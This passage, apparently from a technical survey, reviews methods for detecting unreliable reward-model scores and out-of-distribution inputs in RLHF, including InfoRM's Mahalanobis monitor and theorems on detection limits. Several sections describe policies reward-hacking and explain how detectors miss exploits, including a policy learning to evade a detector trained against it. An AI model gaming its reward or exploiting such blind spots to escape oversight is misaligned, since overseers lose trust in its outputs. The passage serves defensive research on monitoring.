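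Xu and colleagues trained the model on HelpSteer2-Preference, a public preference dataset, and tested it on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on the training or validation data. When they sorted the benchmark comparisons into tenths by uncertainty, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose (p < 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and p < 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench). Chance is not a plausible explanation, but with thousands of comparisons even a modest relation gives a tiny p-value, so the p-values do not measure how many errors a given uncertainty threshold would catch.

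SNGP requires only one network pass per pair, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. Scoring eight responses to a prompt takes eight passes through an ordinary reward model, while comparing every pair takes 28. SNGP also requires training the reward model with the new layer in place.

A simpler relative, the Bayesian linear head, works with a language model whose weights stay fixed. It takes the internal state z of each response, fits a linear reward to the comparisons, and calculates:

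H = λI + Σ_i (z_preferred − z_rejected)(z_preferred − z_rejected)ᵀ

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The sum again runs over the training comparisons. *RewardUQ* uses this version, which omits the p(1 − p) weights to save computation. It works like SNGP, because H is large in directions where the training pairs differed and small elsewhere.

Part of z reflects the prompt, and that part largely cancels when the formula for H subtracts one response's z from the other's. H therefore stays small in those directions, so a single response can get a high u for a reason that doesn't affect any comparison. To check whether a preference is reliable, an engineer can compute u from z_A − z_B instead of z.

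### Reward models that output a distribution

The designs so far add an uncertainty estimate to a model that outputs a single reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single number with a probability distribution. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a network to output the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution for each response. The predicted preference is an average over the possible reward differences:

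P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B²

The average has no simple formula, so training estimates it from random draws of z. The method needs only ordinary comparisons and changes at most ten lines of code in each function it affects.

Training narrows the spread on comparisons that the model predicts correctly and widens it on those it gets wrong. Suppose A's mean reward is 2 higher than B's. With no spread, the model gives an 88% probability that the annotator prefers A, and with a combined standard deviation of 2 it gives about 78%. If the annotator chose A, the wider spread raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.25. If the annotator chose B, it lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.50.

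So s mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from real disagreement between people. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, classifies the variance of such reward models as aleatoric and assigns epistemic uncertainty to Bayesian models, which keep a distribution over the network's weights. An engineer can't assume that s will be large on an input far from the training data, because s is also an output of the network and there were no training labels to check it against there.

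Sun and colleagues did not use s directly as their uncertainty score. They reasoned that a spread matters only in relation to the distance between means, and so they measured how much two reward distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √( 2 s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4 (s₁² + s₂²)) )

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. If the means are 4 apart, it is 0.14 when both standard deviations are 1 and 0.80 when both are 3. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with many other responses.

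This definition has a serious drawback for detecting reward hacking. Like the energy score, it makes a heavily over-scored response look safe, because a response with an extreme reward overlaps with few others. Suppose the rewards of the other responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with the same distribution has an uncertainty of 1. One that exploits the reward model and gets a mean of 8 has an uncertainty of 0.0003, and tripling its standard deviation raises that only to 0.16. Sun and colleagues compare each response with the most recent ones during reinforcement learning, so the overlap would rise again only after many responses had reached the inflated reward.

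Their tests support the method as a detector of label noise. As they reversed more of the training labels, its uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Neither a five-model ensemble nor a multi-headed reward model showed this pattern. This isn't a flaw in the ensemble, because its members are supposed to agree on a comparison that divides people evenly.

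The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues compared the chat portion of RewardBench with five specialized datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Their model gave higher average uncertainty on all five, while the ensemble's uncertainty was nearly the same across the datasets. But they measured uncertainty by how much the rewards for different responses within a dataset overlap. The model easily separates the pairs in the chat portion, with 96% accuracy, so their rewards are far apart and overlap little. A dataset whose responses were all of similar quality would score as uncertain even if the model's training had covered the subject well.

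The comparison also put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Its five members started from the same Llama model, and its score was the standard deviation of raw rewards, which includes differences in level that don't affect preferences. A fairer test would use reward differences for the ensemble and a common reference set for the overlap.

The design did well as a reward model, with 84.2% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for a standard model and 84.8% for the average of five models, which took five times the compute. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption that the reward follows a normal distribution, so the distribution could have two peaks when readers fall into two camps. This describes disagreement more fully, but doesn't by itself make the description reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

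### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a detector aimed specifically at reward hacking. Their reward model, InfoRM, forces everything it uses about a response through a narrow channel of 128 or 256 numbers. A language model reads the prompt and response and outputs a mean and a spread for each number. Random noise of that spread is added to the means, and a small network calculates the reward from the result. Training maximizes:

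log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − β · (KL_preferred + KL_rejected)

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of the compressed numbers is from a standard normal distribution, which would carry no information about the response. Passing on any detail moves the distribution away from the standard normal and incurs a penalty, so the network keeps only details that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. β controls the size of the penalty, and a value of 0.1 worked best in the experiments.

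Miao and colleagues describe the channel as a filter for information that is irrelevant to preference. The objective alone does not guarantee that the channel will filter out shortcuts such as length, because the penalty does not specifically push the network to discard information that helps predict the annotators' choices. In practice, the compression did help. On two datasets, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model.

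To detect hacking, they first collect responses from the starting policy, before reinforcement learning, and calculate the mean m and covariance matrix C of their compressed representations. The score of a new response with representation v is its Mahalanobis distance from that group:

distance = √( (v − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − m) )

This distance measures how far a response is from the mean, relative to how much the reference responses vary in that direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.2 in another. A response 2 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, but a response 2 units away in the second has a distance of 10, which is extreme. The Bayesian linear head's formula works similarly, with the training comparisons as the reference.

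If the reference representations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set a threshold. Miao and colleagues flag a response if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For a representation of 128 numbers, a typical distance is about 11.3 and the threshold is about 13.0. They call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) and track it during training.

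An engineer should measure the false alarm rate on fresh responses from the starting policy rather than assume it is 1%. Miao and colleagues fit the normal distribution only to reference responses inside a high-probability region, which leaves out the most unusual ones and so underestimates how much the reference responses vary. They also transform the representations to try to make hacked responses stand out.

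They tested the detector with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In every combination of model and dataset, the hacked responses clustered much farther from the starting policy's responses than the trained policy's other responses did. But the evidence is a set of plots, which do not give the share of hacked responses that the threshold misses.

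GPT-4's criteria also limit the result to obvious failures. A concise, relevant answer containing a persuasive falsehood would not have counted as hacked, so the experiments do not show where such an answer would fall.

Both the distance measure and the compression mattered. On one model and dataset, Euclidean distance left hacked and normal responses heavily mixed, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly every response. In the internal representation of a standard reward model, outliers were scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. An engineer who calculates Mahalanobis distances on an existing reward model therefore can't expect the same results.

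A high score from this detector means that a response is unlike what the policy used to write. It also means that the response is unlike the reward model's training data if the training comparisons came from the starting policy, but not necessarily otherwise. If the engineer collects reference responses on the same new prompts, the detector will not pick up unfamiliar subjects, because the reference responses cover them too. With reference responses from old prompts, the detector may flag a good answer on a new subject as hacking. A policy that has improved greatly could also produce outliers that deserve their high rewards.

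MOP may be more useful for monitoring a whole training run than for judging single responses. In training with a standard reward model, it stayed low early and rose sharply later, and stopping the run at that rise gave a better policy than letting it continue. MOP adds almost no compute to a run, since the mean and covariance are computed only once and the operations for each distance scale with the square of the channel's width.

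Training with the channel did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench, InfoRM was more accurate than the standard reward model for all four language models, including Llama2-7B (68.7% versus 64.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (78.5% versus 77.3%). On familiar data, the two methods were nearly equal in most cases.

### Four methods under one procedure

Each of these studies used its own data and measure of success, so their results can't be ranked against each other. *RewardUQ* compared four methods under a single procedure: the 20 small networks on a shared state, the eight LoRA adapters, dropout, and the Bayesian linear head. The dropout version used an implicit reward model, which derives its reward from response probabilities. The comparison did not include SNGP, reward distributions or InfoRM.

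The models came from two families, Qwen 3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen 3 is a general language model, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods were tested only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. Training used three datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). All testing was on RewardBench.

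Every method produced a reward r and an uncertainty u for each response, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct answers and penalizes confident wrong ones. With w as the overall accuracy, and CT and CF as the shares of all comparisons that are confident and correct or confident and wrong:

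RS = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the 20 small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork model helped a lot when the language model's weights stayed fixed, as they do for the Bayesian head and the small networks. When those two methods started from general Qwen 3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which train the language model itself. This is probably because a general model's internal state encodes what is useful for predicting text, and a small head can't recover differences in quality that the state doesn't encode.

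Gains in the ranking score shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to the larger models' greater overconfidence. Calibration was reasonable for most combinations and differed little between methods, but the intervals from the small networks became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The ranking score is a poor guide for an engineer who plans to defer uncertain cases. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and its detector marks 400 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones as confident. The score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or about 0.37. Without the detector, every answer is treated as confident, and the score rises to 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36, or about 0.40. But the detector would have sent 160 of the 200 errors to an operator, along with 400 correct answers. The review burden is heavy, but 29% of the flagged cases contain errors,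 compared with 9% of the rest.

The intervals also treat the two scores in a pair separately. The models that gave (3, 1) and (13, 11) agree completely about the preference, but their average scores of 8 and 6 would each have an uncertainty of 7.1. The intervals would overlap, so the comparison would count as unconfident. The penalty on levels reduces this problem for the ensembles in *RewardUQ* but does not remove it on unfamiliar prompts.

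*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a measure closer to deferral. It sorts test examples by estimated uncertainty and calculates the prediction error on the most certain half, which are the examples a reward model would still score if it deferred the other half to humans.

*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its ranking therefore applies to benchmark comparisons and may not hold for responses that a policy has learned to produce. Miao and colleagues provide more direct evidence on those responses, but for only one design.

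### Choosing by access

The choice often depends on what an engineer can see and change.

| Access | Possible designs | Additional requirements | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from one model | Energy score | None | Both rewards are low |
| Scores from several models | Disagreement on score differences | One pass through each model | The models differ about the preference |
| Internal states, with fixed weights | Bayesian linear head, or many small heads | Preference comparisons and brief training of the heads | The training comparisons did not cover this direction, or did not settle it |
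| Full retraining | SNGP | A pairwise model and one extra pass over the data | The pair is far from the training comparisons |
| Full retraining | Reward distribution | Ordinary comparisons | The reward overlaps with many others, often because people disagree |
| Full retraining | InfoRM | Responses from the starting policy | The response is unlike the starting policy's |

An engineer who has access only to scores can build a better detector from several public reward models than from one. Their developers may have used different data and different base networks, which makes shared errors less likely than in an ensemble whose members have a common parent. The models may also use different scales, so the engineer should compare predicted probabilities or rankings, not raw score differences. Some of the disagreement will reflect what each developer wanted the model to prefer, and collecting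 more data would not remove it.

If the network has already had reward training and an engineer can read its internal states, the Bayesian linear head is the method to try first. It takes little compute, did best in most of the *RewardUQ* settings, and can score a pair of responses directly from the difference between their internal states. If the network is a general language model, training adapters is the safer choice.

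Retraining makes sense when the expected shift justifies it. SNGP suits new subjects and new kinds of prompt, because its score depends on distance from the training comparisons. InfoRM suits reinforcement learning, where the prompts stay much the same and the policy's responses change. A system that faces both kinds of shift may need both detectors, because an unfamiliar question with an ordinary-looking answer is unusual in a different way from a familiar question with an answer that exploits the reward model.

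## Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Reward training teaches a network to predict which response people prefer, not to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Yet most detectors calculate their scores from the same network's outputs or internal states. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no better scoring formula can remove some of these detectors' errors. The detectors measure whether an input produces unusual internal states or whether the model is unsure of its answer, but an input from a different distribution can produce ordinary internal states and a confident answer. The paper's experiments used classifiers, mostly of images, so applying the results to reward models requires some extrapolation.

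### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained a small image network to sort photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs, scoring each picture by the Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal state and those for the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Dogs share the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, such as fur and legs. The network had mostly not learned features that separate cats from dogs, because they would not have helped it sort the training classes. Its internal states for dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped, so no distance formula could have told them apart.

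Li and colleagues measured this limit on larger networks by training a linear classifier on the networks' internal states for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so this "oracle" shows roughly how much information the internal states contain for telling the two apart. On the harder test sets, even the oracle made errors. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might remove some of them.

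Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because they also measure distance along directions that are irrelevant to the shift. Suppose an internal state has 100 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones only by a shift of 3 in one direction. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of about 0.97. Over all 100 directions, the squared distance averages 100 for familiar inputs and 109 for unfamiliar ones, but its standard deviation among familiar inputs is about 14, so the AUROC falls to about 0.67.

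When Li and colleagues kept only the directions most useful for detecting a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose the directions, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

Reward models probably have the same weakness, though these experiments did not test them. If none of the training comparisons depended on whether a citation was real, reward training would not favor a feature that separates real citations from invented ones. The reward model's internal state could then be nearly the same for a response with invented sources as for a well-sourced one. However, the underlying language model may have learned the feature in pretraining, whereas the small image network was not pretrained. In a related case, a game-playing agent never represented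 the coin it was supposed to collect.

The compressed channel that Miao and colleagues use keeps only what helps to predict people's choices. This removes many irrelevant directions, which may be why hacked responses stood out so clearly in their plots. But it can also remove the one direction in which some new kind of response would have differed from familiar ones.

### Ambiguous inputs and confident errors

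Other detectors use the model's outputs and treat uncertainty about the answer as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This fails on familiar inputs that are ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes many pictures that show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about these pictures, although they came from the training distribution. When all the familiar test images were of this type, the AUROC for separating them from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

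Detectors that rely on a network's outputs miss unfamiliar inputs that get a confident answer. A network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger ImageNet networks gave confident labels to pictures of striped textures, and output-based detectors did no better than chance on them. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR@95 was above 60% for each of four output-based scores, including the energy score.

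The results on text were worse. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar examples. On SNLI, a dataset of sentences from image captions, FPR@95 was 95% to 96%, no better than guessing. On QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the rate was 83% to 88% in the detailed results, although the paper's main text reports a rate above 92%.

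A missed input does not always lead to an error. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so BART may have correctly labeled most of the captions it failed to flag. BART's labels do not fit QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. FPR@95 counts misses on both datasets equally.

When LeVine and colleagues tested detection methods on reward models, both the energy score and the model's own confidence did badly at detecting translated text. A reward model outputs only two numbers per comparison, while an ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 per image, so a reward model's outputs probably carry less information about whether an input is unfamiliar.

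### Epistemic uncertainty and the size of the training set

Epistemic uncertainty seems better suited to detection, because it measures what the training data left undecided. The usual definition compares the predictions of several models. With H as entropy, which is highest when a prediction is evenly split:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two reward models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that A is better, the average is 0.5. The entropy of that average is 0.69, the average entropy of the two predictions is 0.33, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.37. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if both models give 0.5 or both give 0.9.

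Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because fewer settings of the network's weights remain plausible. In the limit only one setting remains, so every model makes the same prediction and epistemic uncertainty is zero on every input. The detector can then no longer flag unfamiliar inputs. To illustrate this, they trained a linear layer on fixed image features to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training data, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

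The formula for the Bayesian linear head shows how this could happen in a reward model. Suppose the training pairs differ only slightly in some direction, so that each comparison adds 0.001 to the matrix H in that direction, starting from 1. An input that lies one unit along that direction has the following uncertainty:

| Training comparisons | H in this direction | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
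| 1,000 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 101 | 0.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,001 | 0.01 |

With enough data, the estimated uncertainty is low even for a large move in a direction where the training pairs hardly varied. This is justified if the reward is linear in the internal state, but otherwise the models can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example of a straight-line reward model for summary length, more comparisons would lower the uncertainty of every ensemble member without correcting the mistake they share.

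The argument has less force for large networks trained on today's preference datasets. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often disagreed, which suggests that the data was far from determining a single solution. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement among reward models trained on different splits of the data to detect unfamiliar responses, and cites successes with ensembles in vision, language and control. Disagreement can therefore be useful now, but engineers who add many preference comparisons should test the detector again, because its scores may fall on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

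### Density models

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, p(x), and a detector built on it flags improbable inputs. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why this isn't a direct measure of unfamiliarity. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

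The inputs −2 and 2 are equally far from the familiar mean, so a perfect density model gives both a density of 0.054 and the same unfamiliarity score. But they are not equally suspicious. The best evidence is the ratio of the two densities:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) = e^(2x − 2)

At x = 2 the ratio is 7.4, so the input is more typical of the unfamiliar distribution. At x = −2 the ratio is 0.0025, so the input is very probably familiar. A detector that ranks inputs by p(x) doesn't use this information, and its AUROC is about 0.855.

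If the density model wrongly places the familiar mean at μ, far to the left, it fits the familiar data worse as μ goes to minus infinity. But its density then falls steadily from left to right, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio, and its AUROC rises to about 0.921, the highest possible.

The example assumes that the direction of the shift is known. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the absurd model's AUROC would be about 0.079, far worse than chance, but the correct density model would still get 0.855. An accurate density model is a reasonable choice when unfamiliar inputs could shift in either direction, though it is not the best detector for any particular shift.

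Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They fitted normal distributions to the internal states of an ImageNet network, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance toward a simple default, and detection improved at every step. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection fairly well but failed badly on textures, often because it could reconstruct them accurately even though it had not trained on any.

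Density also depends on how finely a model divides its subject into categories. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, spread evenly across breeds, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model that learned these frequencies would assign every dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat, which doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs such as pictures of airplanes.

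Text has a similar problem with length, since each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response. An ordinary response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A bizarre one of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.01, has a total of 10⁻²⁰, so the ordinary response would look far more unusual. Dai and colleagues instead test for a single near-impossible token, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The loss of accuracy they measured on unsupported responses is the best argument for density methods on reward models.

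### What scale improves

Networks with broader pretraining learn more features, so detectors that use them miss fewer unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests on new classes of photograph, a detector that used the network's largest output had an FPR@95 of 80% on ResNet-50, a standard network trained only on ImageNet. The figure was 45% on ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on images from across the internet. Even on the larger network, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best detector did much worse than the oracle.

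Some networks became much better at detection because their pretraining data had included the supposedly unfamiliar classes. This helps users, but it doesn't show that the networks would detect classes that were new to them.

Reward models usually start from language models trained on huge amounts of text, so they should separate a new subject or language from the training comparisons better than the small network separated dogs from cats. This inference is weaker for responses that exploit the reward model, because optimization can produce text unlike anything people write.

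*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a series of reasoning models, reports that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, gave better rewards for unfamiliar responses from the policy. It does not claim that they were better at detecting those responses. Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model still often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the developers took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data. They also left out mathematics prompts, because including them had lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2%. Choosing prompts in advance removes one source of unfamiliar inputs without a detector, but developers can't choose the prompts that users send to a deployed system.

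### What the theorems rule out

The failures above concern particular detectors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could work in general. In their setup, the algorithm learns only from examples of the familiar distribution, then is tested on a mixture in which an unknown share α of inputs is unfamiliar. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs, each made up of a familiar and an unfamiliar distribution, if some algorithm approaches the lowest error its class of detectors allows as it gets more examples, at a rate that holds for every pair.

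Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable over all possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if the learner has at least two different rules for flagging inputs to choose from. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that both distributions can produce. Suppose some response is twice as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. If α is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, flagging that response reduces errors only when 2α > 1 − α, or α > 1/3. The learner can't determine α from familiar examples, so it can't know whether to flag the response. For neural-network detectors with a single familiar class, detection is unlearnable if even one of the pairs considered has overlap.

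Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for any class of detectors that meets three conditions:

- For every possible input, at least one detector in the class flags it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can label in every possible way.
- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a detector in the class can pass as familiar.

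Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension. It follows that some fully connected architecture can learn to separate every non-overlapping pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

The number of possible texts of limited length is finite, so this theorem does not rule out detection for a reward model. But the guarantee has no practical value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens. A detector can meet the definition by flagging everything that is not an exact copy of a training example, but it would need an impossible amount of data before it stopped flagging nearly all new text of a familiar kind.

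Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to AUROC. If, for every input, a class of scoring rules includes one that ranks it as the most unfamiliar, then detection without overlap is not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the class can make. For d = 10¹², this is about 10¹⁵, far fewer than the number of possible texts.

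The responses a reward model is trained on probably also overlap with those it later scores. A language model gives every token some probability, so unless the sampling method cuts off improbable tokens, the model that wrote the training responses could in principle have written any response the optimized policy writes. Optimization changes how often responses occur, and the theorem on overlap applies to this kind of shift.

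### Conditions that make detection possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) made both the negative and the positive results more precise. They distinguish uniform learnability, where we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for every pair, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm always finishes but the number of examples it needs depends on the pair.

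Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection may not be learnable, even non-uniformly. This holds whatever detectors are available and even if the learner knows α, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. No algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best possible guarantee is 9%, while flagging nothing gives an error of 10%. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever some detector in the class makes no errors and the class is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

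Stronger assumptions change the result:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| One of the two densities changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
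| The familiar region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

In the minimum-distance case, every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A simple detector can then pass anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

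For a reward model, it is hard to find a measure of distance for which the assumption holds. Counting changed words works poorly, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Distances between internal states handle paraphrases better, but as the example of the dogs and cats shows, a network can give familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly the same internal state. The spectral normalization that Xu and colleagues use limits how far a network stretches distances, but doesn't ensure that the distances match the differences people care about.

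These theorems all concern guarantees over large collections of possible shifts, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail on a particular shift. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data have favorable properties. A good test result is therefore evidence about the shifts in the test.

Any detector that produces a single score can miss unfamiliar inputs that score the same as familiar ones. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) proved that whenever different inputs can share a score, as they do in practice, at least two other input distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. For example, a detector that scored responses by length alone could not detect a policy that wrote falsehoods of ordinary length. Training a policy against a detector can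 lead the policy to produce responses that the detector misses.

Jaziri and colleagues also found that standard detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well but gave similar scores to very different shifts, such as altered images and new classes. Their method adds noise to an input, removes it with a diffusion model, and takes several measurements during the process. On images and tables, it detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the best existing methods and identified the type of shift. They did not develop it for text, but the reasoning supports recording several scores for a reward model, since the type of shift affects what to do next. An unfamiliar subject calls for new comparisons, whereas a response that exploits the reward model may be a reason to stop the training run.

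### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

An engineer who knows the type of shift can collect examples of it and train a detector on them. Li and colleagues found that this works only when the examples resemble the inputs that arrive later. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as its familiar classes and a third class, "unfamiliar", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network flagged bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, as unfamiliar, but failed to flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

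Outlier exposure uses such examples in a different way. The classifier trains on its usual task and also learns to give every class the same probability on a set of outliers:

loss = loss on familiar images + 0.5 × (loss on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target)

Li and colleagues applied this method to a classifier of small photographs in ten classes. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which were very different from the outliers. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on mildly changed images, such as blurred or noisy pictures of the same ten classes, and it also fell on familiar images. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of images misclassifies some that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

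The equivalent for a reward model would be to train it to give equal rewards to both responses in an unfamiliar pair. None of the work described here measured the downside, but LeVine and colleagues' model still did clearly better than chance on translated responses. Training it to score such pairs equally would make them easy to detect but would also discard a partly reliable judgment.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) offers a way to get outliers when real ones are scarce, which is to have a language model write them. It tested the idea on nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar text datasets. The results depended heavily on how different the datasets were:

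| Dataset pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Four pairs with very different text | FPR@95 of 0% |
| Two pairs with similar text | FPR@95 of 10% to 13% |
| Two further pairs | FPR@95 of 56% and 66% |
| One pair for a reward model | 94.8% of inputs classified correctly |

The reward model in the last row had two outputs, the usual score and a label for whether the input was familiar. The label was meant to let developers discard scores in categories where a reward model does badly, since some models are very good at judging chat but poor at judging reasoning. The 94.8% is promising but can't be compared with the other rows, which give FPR@95.

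Training on synthetic outliers need not have the drawback that Li and colleagues found. Outlier exposure changes the classifier's own predictions, but a familiarity label is a separate output. If an engineer freezes the network and trains only that output, the reward scores don't change. However, the frozen network may lack the feature that would reveal the unfamiliar input, as with the dogs. Training the whole network on both tasks could add the feature but might also change the scores. A separate detection network avoids both problems but requires training and running another model.

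Mild shifts remain a problem in all three cases. If the synthetic outliers include paraphrases or translations, the detector will flag inputs that the reward model often judges correctly, creating unnecessary work for the operator. If they include only very different text, the detector will probably miss shifts like those in the two worst dataset pairs.

An engineer can estimate how well such a detector generalizes by holding out one type of outlier at a time during training, then testing on that type. For a reward model, the types might be new subjects, new languages, responses from other language models, and exploits saved from earlier training runs. A detector that catches the types it trained on but misses each one held out will protect the reward model only against shifts the engineer has already thought of.

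## Setting the threshold and counting the reviewers' work

A detector needs a threshold before it can flag anything, and the threshold determines how many cases people have to review. Engineers usually set it using only familiar data. They set aside, say, 2,000 familiar inputs that the reward model did not train on, score them with the detector, and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. About 5% of later familiar inputs will then score above it. The true false-alarm rate is probably between 4% and 6% with 2,000 inputs, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 8% with only 200.

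This method controls false alarms but not misses, because it sets the threshold using only familiar inputs. Suppose familiar scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the threshold at 1.64. At that threshold, 9% of unfamiliar inputs pass if their scores average 3 with the same spread, and 74% pass if their scores average 1.

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that thresholds chosen this way let 60% to 96% of unfamiliar inputs pass on OpenOOD, a set of image benchmarks. They add that collecting a small set of unfamiliar examples before launch would not solve the problem, because the kind of unfamiliar input can change later while the familiar inputs stay the same.

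### When a review is worth its cost

The percentile method also does not account for the loss from an error, L, or the cost of a review, c. For a given input, the reward model is wrong with probability p_model and the reviewer with probability p_reviewer.

expected cost of using the reward model = p_model × L

expected cost of asking = c + p_reviewer × L

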